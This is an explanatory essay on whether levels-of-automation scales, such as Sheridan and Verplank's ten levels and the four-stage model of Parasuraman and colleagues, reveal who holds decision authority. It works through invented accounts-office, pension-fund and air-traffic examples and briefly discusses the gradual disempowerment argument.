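# Can levels of automation show who holds decision authority?

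## What is the difference between automating a task and handing over a decision?

Levels of automation are scales that describe how people and machines divide a job between them. Engineers and psychologists have written many of them since the 1970s, for undersea robots, aircraft cockpits, cars and, more recently, AI agents. The best known is the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, which runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later divided a job into four stages and gave each stage its own level. These scales may not show who is in charge, although people often read them that way. A machine can do more and more of a job while a person still decides what the job is. It is also possible for a person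 to keep a visible part in a job after someone or something else has taken over the decisions.

In an invented example, a clerk in the accounts office of a building firm goes through the unpaid invoices each morning and picks the ones the firm will pay that day. Software then fills in the bank details, sends the transfers and updates the ledger, all of which the clerk used to do by hand. A year later the firm installs a new version that picks the invoices itself and lists them on the screen, and the clerk presses a key to release the payments.

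The firm employs one clerk throughout. At first the software replaced only the clerk's labour, and the clerk still chose which payments to make. The new version took over that choice too, although the clerk may look more important to an observer than before, because no money leaves the account until the clerk presses the key.

Task substitution means that a machine does work that a person did or could do, regardless of who decides what to do. Decision authority is the power to settle what happens, including the power to refuse, stop or change it. The new version took most of that power from the clerk but did not necessarily give it to a machine. If the finance manager wrote a rule that the firm pays its oldest invoices first, up to a daily limit, the manager decides and the software applies the rule.

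### Automation and the allocation of functions

The word "automation" does not distinguish between the two arrangements in the accounts office. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) collects definitions going back to 1956, when one author described automation as replacing people with machines or using machines to control machines. In 1991 Charles Billings proposed a definition that many researchers adopted, covering any process that controls a function or task without human intervention. A payment list that waits for a keypress may not fit that definition, because a person intervenes every time.

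Parasuraman and colleagues define automation more broadly, as a device or system that carries out, partly or fully, a function that a person previously carried out or conceivably could. The word "partly" means the definition covers the list that is held until someone presses the key, and "conceivably could" extends it to work that no clerk ever did, such as comparing every new invoice with ten years of old ones overnight.

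A task here is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as sending one transfer. A function is the more general thing that tasks serve, such as moving money or choosing which invoices to pay. So the wide definition covers both software that only sends payments and software that picks them, but the two take over different functions. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris made a similar distinction in 1995, in a set of five modes that Gawron reproduces. In the mode they called decision support, the system suggests and the human decides and acts. In "consensual" AI, the human concurs, but the system decides and acts. An observer could easily confuse the two modes, since in each a suggestion appears and a person responds.

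Function allocation is the assignment of parts of a job to people or machines. For decades, designers relied on psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people at many of the tasks Fitts thought people did better. Another problem is that ability alone doesn't settle who should decide. Even if a machine is better at picking invoices, a firm may have good reason to leave the choice to a person, for instance because that person is accountable for the money. A designer who allocates functions only by ability will reassign decisions along with the work and may never notice.

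### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the current vocabulary for human involvement comes from remote control, where there was a literal loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a diagram by Sheridan and co-workers in which information runs from a machine's sensors to a controller and instructions run back to its motors. A person can join this loop through a computer. In the resulting arrangement, called supervisory control, the machine decides and acts by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

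A machine can make many decisions within a task while a person keeps decision authority, as with an undersea manipulator arm from Sheridan's laboratory at MIT. The operator could teach the arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut half a circle, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the resistance exceeded a threshold, the nut was still on and the arm tried again; if not, the arm put the nut in a box. The computer judged after each turn whether the nut had come free, but the operator had decided that it should come off, had set the threshold, and could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

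The phrase "human in the loop" has since spread to systems with no such circuit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) separates three lineages. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses that developers can use for further training. Wilson and colleagues describe a person "on the loop" as one who could intervene but does not have to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. Some works, such as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), treat on-the-loop oversight as another name for supervisory control, but this leaves out the ability of Sheridan's supervisor to reprogram the machine.

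Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture of a person "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test of whether the process can produce an output without the person's contribution. If it can't, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it produces one by default but the person can prevent or alter it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. The same driver can have both roles. If the car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes but selects its own route unless overridden, the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

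This test is much clearer than the metaphor, and it puts the clerk in the loop under both versions of the software, because nothing goes out without the clerk's selection in one or the clerk's keypress in the other. Baum and Laux accept this result and count any endorsement that the process requires as a gate, "however routine". They mean to describe a causal position, and add that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to make that position effective. Someone who learns that a system has a human in the loop therefore knows that it cannot run without one, but not whether that human decides anything.

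### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Researchers on automated vehicles needed words for the missing part. Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed four concepts in 2012, which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, have since extended with autonomy and accountability. The original four are these:

- Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, select a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time and tools.
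- Authority is what an actor may and may not do.
- Control is influence strong enough to bring a situation into a state the actor prefers, or to keep it there.
- Responsibility is a duty that others assign to an actor beforehand and for which they hold the actor to account afterwards.

Ability makes control possible and authority permits it, but a person can have both and still do nothing. The framework's main rule concerns proportion. For any share of the control over a job,

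responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should not have to answer for more than they had the authority to influence, and they should not be given authority they lack the means to use. Suppose the clerk's morning list holds 600 payments and the clerk has ten minutes, enough to examine a dozen properly. The clerk may refuse any of the 600 and answers for all of them, so responsibility does not exceed authority. But authority exceeds ability by 588 payments, which breaks the second part of the rule even though nobody has taken any right away from the clerk. Real cases are rarely this neat, and people tend to put numbers on responsibility only after an accident, when a court has to divide the damages. Flemisch and colleagues point to the same fault in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for a machine they lacked sufficient ability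 to control.

Authority also has two levels. Control authority is the right to exercise a given share of control, and change authority is the right to alter the shares. In prototype cars from HAVEit, a European research project, the driver could switch between three modes, ranging from light assistance to automation of most of the driving. The automation could normally only propose a change, but it could make one itself in a few situations, such as to brake in an emergency or when the driver did not respond to repeated requests to take over. Even in an emergency, the driver kept the right to take back control. This broke the designers' own rule that the right to control should come with the ability to do so, because a driver who reacts too slowly no longer has that ability. The designers knowingly accepted this because the law required that drivers could always override the system.

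The clerk has less authority than those drivers had. The clerk can refuse a payment, which is control authority. Going back to the version in which the clerk picked the invoices would take change authority, which the finance director probably has. If each payment on the list is defensible but the policy behind the list is bad, the clerk has no particular payment to refuse.

Someone has to assign both kinds of authority. The 2012 framework places the system's developers and evaluators, along with their equipment, in a "meta-system" outside the working pair of human and machine. They decide who may do what before operation begins and usually revisit those decisions only afterwards, for example after an accident. Flemisch and colleagues class rules laid down in advance as indirect control, but they doubt how much control such rules provide. As time passes and situations grow more complex, the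 outcome depends less on the rule, until most of the people concerned would no longer call it control. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as human involvement in a running system only if the person who set them can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits; otherwise, they consider the limits only part of the design.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole draw a related distinction between formal and real authority in organisations. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds that right.

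### Why the difference matters outside engineering

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over whole societies through many small replacements of this sort, without any machine seizing power. It observes that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that needs taxes and soldiers has to keep taxpayers and soldiers reasonably content. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so the people who do the work also direct much of what the economy produces.

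If machines do the work instead, both kinds of steering weaken. Competition speeds this up, since a company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that does not. We also can't rely on one system to rescue another. If a state supports citizens who no longer earn, it gains leverage over them and loses a reason to listen to them. The closest historical parallel Kulveit and colleagues give is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or similar sources and depends less on its citizens.

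Their argument also blurs the line between task and decision. Soldiers don't choose their orders, but they can refuse them, so replacing a soldier with a machine removes a possible refusal as well as automating a task. Similarly, an assistant who typed the building firm's transfers could have queried a strange one. People whose jobs consist of executing other people's decisions often have an unofficial power to stop them, which is lost when the job is automated. Since decision authority includes the power to refuse, automating how a decision is carried out can shift some authority even when the same person still makes the choice.

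The larger forecast is less certain. It rests on reasoning about incentives and historical analogy, and nobody has measured the erosion it predicts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption affects how far and how fast the process might go, but it matters less to the point about soldiers and taxpayers, which depends only on whether an institution still needs them.

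Delegating a decision does not by itself mean losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter the objectives, the rules and the authority they have granted. This is change authority on the scale of a society. On this account, people would be permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and they could still hold formal authority after that. The influence would not necessarily pass to machines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one respondent imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, which would increase the owners' influence.

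Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Someone would have to classify each decision, and company records may not show how much the AI contributed. When a board approves an acquisition that an AI system proposed and priced, the minutes record a decision by the board.

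## What do Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels measure?

Descriptions of levels of automation differ on what the levels measure. Counting the corporate decisions that AI systems make would require grading each decision by the machine's part in it, and some descriptions encourage using the ten-level scale for this. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) treats a level as reflecting "human control versus computer control of a given task". Other researchers have read the levels as a ratio of the machine's work to the person's, or as a measure of how authoritative the machine is. The accounts software illustrates the difference between these quantities.

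The scale began as one table in a 188-page report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person operates remotely. The report reviews how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' arms and sensors. It also covers propulsion, programming languages, the performance of human operators and mathematical models of their behaviour.

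Divers were nearing the limits of depth and skill, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Factory-style fixed automation could not replace them because many undersea jobs are different each time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do such jobs alone. The MIT group proposed adding modest computer help to remotely operated machines while the operator kept the higher-level planning and decisions. They expected computers to take over some of the operator's functions eventually, but to increase the demand on other functions.

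### Sharing and trading control

In their 1978 report, Sheridan and Verplank distinguish two ways a person and a computer can divide control. The person and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. When they share, the computer can relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend what the operator could do alone. When they trade, the computer can back up the operator in case the operator fails, or replace the operator for a while.

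Cars now offer both shared and traded control, sometimes in the same vehicle. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a driver who feels guiding forces on the steering wheel while adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car in front. This driver shares control of the steering and has traded away control of the speed. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any system in which the automation is imperfect and the person matters. Under the stricter definition they adopt, a system that only gives warnings or advice does not share control, since the person still has to make the decision and carry it out.

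Neither word specifies who has change authority, meaning who may begin or end the exchange. Drivers switch cruise control on and off themselves, but emergency braking, which also trades control, can start by itself and override the driver.

### The ten levels

The ten-level scale concerns a single decision and the action that follows from it. The best-known version is a short list that Parasuraman and colleagues reprinted in 2000. The table below paraphrases that list in plain words, and its last column shows what changes at each step.

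| Level | What the computer does | What passes to the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Finding the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Discarding options |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommending |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Execution |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | What happens if the person does nothing |
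| 7 | Carries it out, then has to tell the person | The last word before the action |
| 8 | Carries it out and tells the person only if asked | Freedom from having to report unasked |
| 9 | Carries it out and tells the person only if it decides to | The choice of whether to inform |
| 10 | Decides everything, acts and ignores the person | Whatever is left |

The steps up to level 4 are about choice. At level 5 the computer takes over execution, and levels 6 and 7 reduce what the person can do to prevent it. Levels 7 to 9 give the computer the same power over the action, because it acts without permission at each of them, and differ in whether the person finds out. The number therefore goes up for three different reasons, and a reader who knows only that one system scores two points higher than another can't tell which reason applies.

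Using a single number also means assuming that choice, execution and notice change together. We could instead grade each one separately, with four grades for each. The computer could offer no options, all of them, a few or one. It could leave the action to the person, act on approval, act unless vetoed, or act regardless. It could report always, on request, when it chose to, or never. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the scale includes ten. Some of the others make no sense, such as asking for approval of an action without revealing what it is, but many describe real arrangements.

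Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no level for a machine that chooses what to do while a person does the work. For example, a warehouse system may tell a worker which shelf to walk to next, and the firm may discipline a worker who goes elsewhere. Level 4 comes closest, because the computer suggests one action and a person carries it out, but at that level the person is free to ignore the suggestion. The warehouse worker has lost the authority to decide where to go next, even though no machine has taken over any of the walking.

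The short list also leaves out the opposite arrangement. In the first version of the accounts software, the clerk picked the invoices and the software sent the money. Level 1 doesn't fit because it requires the person to do everything, and level 2 doesn't fit because the software offered no options. The second version, in which the software picks the invoices and waits for a keypress, fits level 5 exactly. Since the list covers only the clerk's new position, it is hard to use it to measure what the clerk lost.

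### The missing human column

The original table covered the old software. In the 1978 wording of level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement, as when a clerk chooses the payments and the software makes them. In the short list, level 1 became the level at which the computer gives no assistance.

Two other changes of wording affect how much power the person has. At level 6 of the 1978 table, the computer informs the person with plenty of time left to stop the action, whereas the 2000 list gives the person only a restricted time for a veto. At level 10 of the 1978 table, the computer does the job if it decides that the job should be done. This is the only level of the original scale that covers whether to do something rather than how, and the 2000 list includes that decision only as part of the computer deciding "everything".

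The numbering also differs between versions of the scale. Sheridan's 2014 version has nine levels. Its level 9 is a computer that acts and ignores the human, which is level 10 on the 2000 list, and it omits the level at which the computer decides whether to report to the human. At level 3, the computer ranks the alternatives instead of narrowing them down, so the person can still choose the lowest-ranked option. A claim that a product operates at "level 3" or "level 9" therefore means little without the version of the scale.

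The largest difference is in the layout. Beside each description, the 1978 table had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows joining them. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich reconstructed the entry for level 6 in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2017). There, the person asks for options, and the computer finds them and selects an action. The computer starts the action if the person approves, or if a set time passes without an objection. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich argue that the original showed two parties who depended on each other, but that the short list lost the human side of this exchange and led readers to see only a machine with more or less autonomy.

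The short list leaves out the person's initial request, which may be the most important omission for the question of authority. Every line has the computer as its subject, and the list begins with the computer already offering options or acting, so a reader can't tell whether a person asked for the decision to be made. An operator who orders an arm to remove a nut and lets it choose how has a different standing from one who discovers that the arm has started removing nuts.

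Johnson and Bradshaw had been making a broader version of this complaint for some years. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, which they wrote with colleagues, argues that several approaches to joint work between people and machines, including function allocation, supervisory control and adjustable autonomy, use levels of autonomy both to benchmark the machine's performance and to decide which tasks to give it. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence. The designer breaks a job into the capacities it requires and asks, for each, whether the person or the machine can supply it alone, can supply it unreliably, can only contribute to it, or can't help at all.

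This analysis leads to three requirements. Each party should be able to observe the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability). The third is close to what Flemisch and colleagues call control. To meet it, a designer must ask whether an operator can change the machine's course halfway through, which the ten levels don't specify. But coactive design is a method for building good teams. Designers can use it to find that an operator needs a way to redirect the machine, but someone outside the team still decides whether the operator gets one and what the team is for.

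### Buying a block of shares

Buying shares, a decision that Parasuraman and colleagues mention, illustrates these gaps. In this example, the trustees of a pension fund decide to put one million euros into a European electricity company. A data firm supplies a list of 40 companies that qualify, and a portfolio manager has to buy a block of shares in one of them with the help of a program. At each level, we can ask who could have produced a different outcome.

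At level 2, the program displays all 40 companies, and the manager picks one and places the order. The manager could have bought any of the others, or nothing. Because the manager places the order, they could even have bought a company that wasn't on the list. The data firm could also have changed the outcome, without anyone noticing, by leaving out the company the manager would have liked best.

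At level 4 the program suggests one company. The manager has the same rights as before and may ignore the suggestion, but using those rights takes more work because the manager has to find the alternatives without help. Whoever wrote the rule that picks the company, who could be the program's supplier or a colleague, now has much more influence than at level 2.

At level 5, the program places the order only if the manager approves it, so the manager can prevent the purchase. Whether the manager can make a different purchase depends on the rest of the software, such as whether the screen has a button for choosing another company or only one for rejecting the program's choice. With only a reject button, the manager can keep the fund out of a bad company but can't invest it in a good one.

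At level 6, the program announces the purchase and goes ahead unless the manager objects in time. Approval leads to a purchase at both levels 5 and 6, and refusal prevents it at both. The levels differ only when the manager doesn't respond, in which case the purchase goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch separates these two levels.

How much this matters depends on how often the manager is silent. Let *s* be the chance that the manager does not respond before the time runs out, and *r* the chance that a manager who does respond refuses. Suppose also that an unanswered request at level 5 lapses after the same interval, and that the manager judges the purchase in the same way at both levels. The chance that the fund buys the shares is then

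level 5: (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)

level 6: (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *s*

and the difference between them is *s*, the chance of silence. Say the manager refuses one purchase in ten. If the time limit is a day and the manager misses only 2% of requests, the fund buys in about 88% of cases at level 5 and 90% at level 6, and moving up a level changes very little. If the limit is ten seconds and the manager misses 95% of requests, the figures are 4.5% and 99.5%. A level 6 program with a ten-second limit is thus almost a level 7 program, which buys every time, while one with a generous limit is almost level 5. The time limit does more than the level to determine how much power the manager has, and the scale doesn't specify it. The 1978 wording at least required plenty of time. (Whether an approval reflects any real judgement is another matter, which this arithmetic ignores.)

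The scale does not measure whether anyone can undo an action. At level 7, the program buys the shares and then tells the manager, who couldn't have prevented the purchase but can sell the shares a minute later, at the new market price and with a second set of fees. That may be a tolerable remedy for shares. Level 7 also covers an underwater arm that cuts the wrong cable, where no such remedy exists.

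At level 10, the program chooses the company, buys the shares and ignores the manager, who now has no influence over the purchase. The trustees and the data firm still have some, because the trustees could have chosen a different industry and the data firm a different list. If the fund's head of trading can rewrite the program's rules every evening, or switch it off, that person has a great deal of decision authority over a system with the highest possible score. The program would also score 10 if nobody at the fund could alter or stop it, because "ignores the human" refers only to the operator at the screen and the scale doesn't cover anyone else.

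The same people were also involved at the lower levels. In this example, the trustees could have decided to buy into electricity companies, the data firm drawn up the list of 40, the software supplier set the time limit, and the head of trading chosen to run the program at level 6 instead of level 5. The levels don't specify who makes any of these decisions. The manager might make all of them at level 7 but none at level 2.

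The last of them, the power to choose the level, is a form of change authority. Sheridan comes close to this idea when he distinguishes adaptable automation, whose settings a person has to change, from adaptive automation, which works differently depending on some measured condition, such as an aircraft's altitude or the density of traffic. Two trading programs might both run at level 6 on an ordinary day, but one stays there until the manager changes the setting, while the other moves itself to level 7 when prices start to fall quickly. Their scores are the same until prices fall, which is when the difference matters most. Sheridan sees a case for letting automation take over when an operator has too much to do, but asks how designers could measure workload quickly and reliably, and how long the automation should wait before it takes control.

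The score also depends on which decision we grade. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe a hierarchy of goals and means, in which the reasons for a decision lie one level up and the resources for carrying it out lie one level down. The fund invests in electricity to pay pensions. It does this by buying shares in a particular company, and it splits the order into small purchases over an afternoon. If the manager picks the company and a program times the purchases without consulting anyone, the program is at level 10 for the timing and has no part in the choice of company. A firm could therefore report only the timing to look highly automated, or only the choice of company to reassure a regulator.

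### A description for one operator and one machine

Defenders of the scale can reply that it was not meant as a theory of power. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to lay out the ways one operator and one computer might divide a job, so that engineers could think about the alternatives. Sheridan has since rejected some of the ways engineers used the scale. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), he explained in 2018 that the levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation", and gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

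This reply is persuasive for the setting the scale came from. An undersea operator usually knew who had set the goal, because the operator had typed it in, and could take back control of the arm at any moment. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Planning includes setting subgoals, but within task goals that someone has already given. They also hold that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, since the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. On that assumption, a high level means only that the computer has discretion over work that a person has assigned. Sheridan's 2014 wording fits this reading. The task comes from elsewhere, and the computer suggests "ways to do the task" or, at the top of the scale, "chooses a method".

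The same publication treats authority as a separate matter. Sheridan notes that blame is often hard to assign after a failure, for instance when the software was not designed for what occurred or the crew slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. He concludes that developers need a policy with clear guidelines for allocating authority and responsibility. Such a policy would be unnecessary if the scale already allocated them. In the 1980s, human-factors researchers still listed as an open question whether the operator or the computer should have authority, and under what circumstances.

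The defence is weaker for later uses of the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, presented their 2000 model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated" and how far, which sounds much more like a prescription. Other researchers judged the levels by that claim and found them inadequate. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises a 2018 journal debate in which the engineer David Kaber collected conceptual criticisms of such scales, including that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes" and do not address the right design question. Sheridan replied that design would remain a matter of experience and trial and error.

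A single score can be a poor description of even one operator and one machine. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy discuss, when something is extremely wrong, an electronic trigger starts emergency safeguards, such as inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. The human supervisor has to take the follow-up actions, and handles less threatening failures without the automatic safeguards. The plant is therefore near the top of the scale for one kind of fault and near the bottom for another. An average of the two levels would be wrong for both, so the scale works best when its user first names a particular decision in particular conditions. The user can then tell from the score how much of that decision the operator's computer handles, when the operator can step in, and whether the operator will hear about it afterwards.

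## What does dividing automation into four stages add?

A machine can take over parts of a job that come before or after the decision. The job involves finding out what is happening, working out what it means, choosing what to do, and doing it. The ten-level scale covers only the last two. Parasuraman and colleagues kept the scale for the choice and added a separate range, from fully manual to fully automatic, for each of the other three parts, so a system has four levels instead of one.

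The four stages come from a simplified account of how people process information, in which a person senses something, makes sense of it, decides and responds. The matching machine functions are information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. The paper that proposed them acknowledges that real thinking is less orderly, but the model only had to give engineers useful categories. Many of the paper's examples come from aviation, where the categories are fairly easy to see.

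### From the radar to the keypress

Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. A civilian radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern has a low level of automation at this stage, while a military radar may lock on to the targets it detects. At moderate levels the system also organises the data, for example by listing aircraft in order of priority or highlighting one that may have a problem. Filtering is more complex, because the system shows the controller only the items it selects. Highlighting leaves the other aircraft on the screen, so controllers who distrust it can check them, but filtering may remove that option.

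Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. At a low level, a predictor display in a cockpit extends the course of a nearby aircraft to show where it is heading. At higher levels, the machine combines several variables into one value. For instance, when two runways have converging approach paths, a display can project one line of aircraft onto the other, which the controller would otherwise have to imagine.

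For decision selection, Parasuraman and colleagues use the ten levels and compare two systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. They place the ground-proximity warning system at level 4, because it recommends a single manoeuvre that the pilot can ignore. They place automatic ground collision avoidance, a system for combat aircraft, at level 7, because it takes control if the pilot does not. (Level 6 arguably fits it too, since a pilot who pulls up in time leaves the system with nothing to do.)

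Automating action implementation replaces the person's hand or voice. When an aircraft crosses from one sector of airspace into the next, the first controller hands it over to the second. With an automated handoff, the first controller decides to transfer the aircraft and presses one key, and the system carries out the transfer. Similarly, a photocopier that collates and staples saves the user a lot of handling without affecting what the user copies.

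Each stage has its own level because designers can automate one without automating the next. In one hospital, software might diagnose a patient with no help from the doctor, who then chooses the treatment with no help from the software. Another hospital might reverse these roles. If each hospital received only one overall score, the two scores could easily be the same.

### Two profiles of an accounts office

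Suppose the building firm extends its accounts software to read incoming invoices, match them with delivery notes and forecast the bank balance. In one version, the clerk sees these results alongside every unpaid invoice and chooses which invoices to pay, and the software sends the transfers. In another, the software chooses the invoices, pays them and then tells the clerk. The levels below are invented and run from 1 to 10 at every stage, although Parasuraman and colleagues number only the levels of decision selection.

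| Stage | Clerk picks | Software picks |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 8 | 8 |
| Information analysis | 8 | 8 |
| Decision selection | 2 | 7 |
| Action implementation | 9 | 9 |

In the version where the clerk picks, the machine does nearly all the work and the clerk chooses from the full list, which is task substitution on a large scale. The columns differ in only one row, so a reader can see that the other version takes over the choice and nothing else. This is the model's best case for separating the work from the decision. The averages, 6.75 and 8, would suggest a small upgrade to a product that was already highly automated.

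Averages can even rank systems in the wrong order. In a third office, the clerk types in the invoices and checks them by hand, and a program then decides which ones to pay and pays them, ignoring the clerk. The levels might be 3, 3, 10 and 9. Their average is 6.25, the lowest of the three offices, although this clerk has no say over the payments.

The four stages are not fully independent. At level 7 the computer carries out its own choice, so a system with level 7 for decision selection must also have some automation of action. The model can describe the warehouse system that directs a worker from shelf to shelf, since decision selection can be highly automated while action stays manual. However, none of the ten levels covers an instruction that the worker must follow.

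### How designers are supposed to choose the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the profile as a design tool. The designer picks a stage, proposes a level for it and then asks how that level would affect the people who work with the system. These effects are the primary criteria, and there are four of them:

- mental workload, which automation should reduce but sometimes increases;
- situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next;
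- complacency, or failing to check a machine because it is usually right;
- loss of skill through lack of practice.

The designer then applies secondary criteria, mainly how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do, and revises the level if the results are poor. The risk of a decision is the harm an error would do multiplied by the probability of that error. A high level of decision automation may be acceptable if the risk is low, or if a person would have no time to respond.

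For future air traffic control, "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" recommends high levels of automation for acquiring and analyzing information, provided the system proves reliable. It allows high levels for decision selection only when the risk is low. Otherwise, the computer should at most suggest an option, which is level 4. If designers still automate a risky decision more heavily, they should leave part of the action to a person, who then has a last chance to catch an error.

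These recommendations would leave controllers in charge of risky decisions only because of how people perform. If tests showed that controllers chose worse than the machine and coped equally well with its failures, the same criteria would favour giving the machine the decision. None of the main criteria concerns who ought to decide. The advice to keep a person in the action stage has a similar limit, because a last chance to catch an error is of little use to someone who is not allowed to refuse the instruction.

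With adaptive automation, the levels can also change while the system is running. In a combat aircraft, a sudden threat might switch the defensive systems to a high level, or the aircraft might take over if the pilot loses consciousness. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) treat adaptive automation as a way to manage an operator's workload over time, whereas a fixed intermediate level is meant to keep the operator involved.

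Each of the four stages has its own level of automation, so the effect of a change depends on which stage's level changes. If a system starts to predict flight paths during a busy hour, the controller has more help with the same choice. If it moves decision selection from level 4 to level 6, it also changes what happens when the controller is too busy to answer, which is most likely during a busy hour.

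Someone also has to decide when the levels change. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, treats this as a separate design decision from choosing which functions to automate. Neither the four levels nor the earlier ten specify who has this authority, and research on the benefits of adaptive automation often doesn't either. Jessica Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. But the study's eligibility rules allowed both systems that changed their own level and systems whose users changed it. An average over both kinds can show that changing levels helps, but not whether it helps to let the operator make the change.

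### Decisions made before the decision stage

The best case above depends on the clerk seeing the whole list. Suppose the firm has 600 unpaid invoices and the software shows only the 40 it classifies as urgent. The clerk can pay any of the 40 but can't pay the other 560, or even know which ones they are. A designer who thinks of invoices as information would call this filtering, which belongs to the acquisition stage, while one who thinks of them as options would call it narrowing the list, which is level 3 of decision selection. The clerk has lost part of the choice either way, but only the second description shows this.

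Highlighting is milder because everything stays visible, but it can also steer people. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a simulated air traffic control experiment in which highlighting drew attention to aircraft that might come into conflict and more advanced automation could fail. Reliable highlighting could help participants notice that failure. When the highlighting also failed, they were worse at detecting the advanced automation's failure, and the paper concludes that they had relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. They kept all their authority, since they could look at any aircraft on the screen, but what they noticed depended partly on the machine.

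Parasuraman and colleagues offer a way to tell analysis from decision. A system that analyses only draws inferences, while one that decides has to make assumptions, explicit or implicit, about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. For example, forecasting where an aircraft will be in two minutes doesn't require judging whether a collision is worse than a delay.

This principle is sound, but many products that look like analysis fail it. An alarm is a simple example. Let *p* be the probability that two aircraft will come too close, *m* the cost of staying silent when they do, and *f* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pm*, and sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*f*. The alarm is therefore worth sounding when

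*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

If a missed conflict is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the warning threshold is a 1% chance of conflict. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. When two aircraft have a 4% chance of conflict, the controller gets a warning only with the lower threshold. Whoever set the threshold has already decided how likely a conflict must be to warrant the controller's attention, even though the controller appears to make every decision in both cases.

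Rankings can contain value judgments in the same way. Suppose the firm owes a joiner €2,000 and a steel supplier €50,000. The software estimates an 80% chance that the joiner will stop work if the firm doesn't pay this week, and a 10% chance that the steel supplier will. Sorting by probability puts the joiner first. Sorting by probability multiplied by the amount owed puts the steel supplier first (€5,000 against €1,600). Both lists use the same forecasts and differ only in what the firm cares about. A clerk who pays from the top until the day's limit runs out is following the preferences of whoever chose the formula.

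Defenders of the model could reply that such scores belong in the decision stage because they contain costs and values, which the model's own principle places there. That seems right, but then nobody can determine a system's profile from the screen without also examining the formula. It also isn't clear what level the system should get, because the ten levels don't include a computer that shows every option in an order that favours some of them. Current products are hard to classify by stage too. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) describes a class of AI models that may score an input, rank items or select the next action, so the same component could fall in the decision stage or outside it. In some trained models, the stages merge completely.

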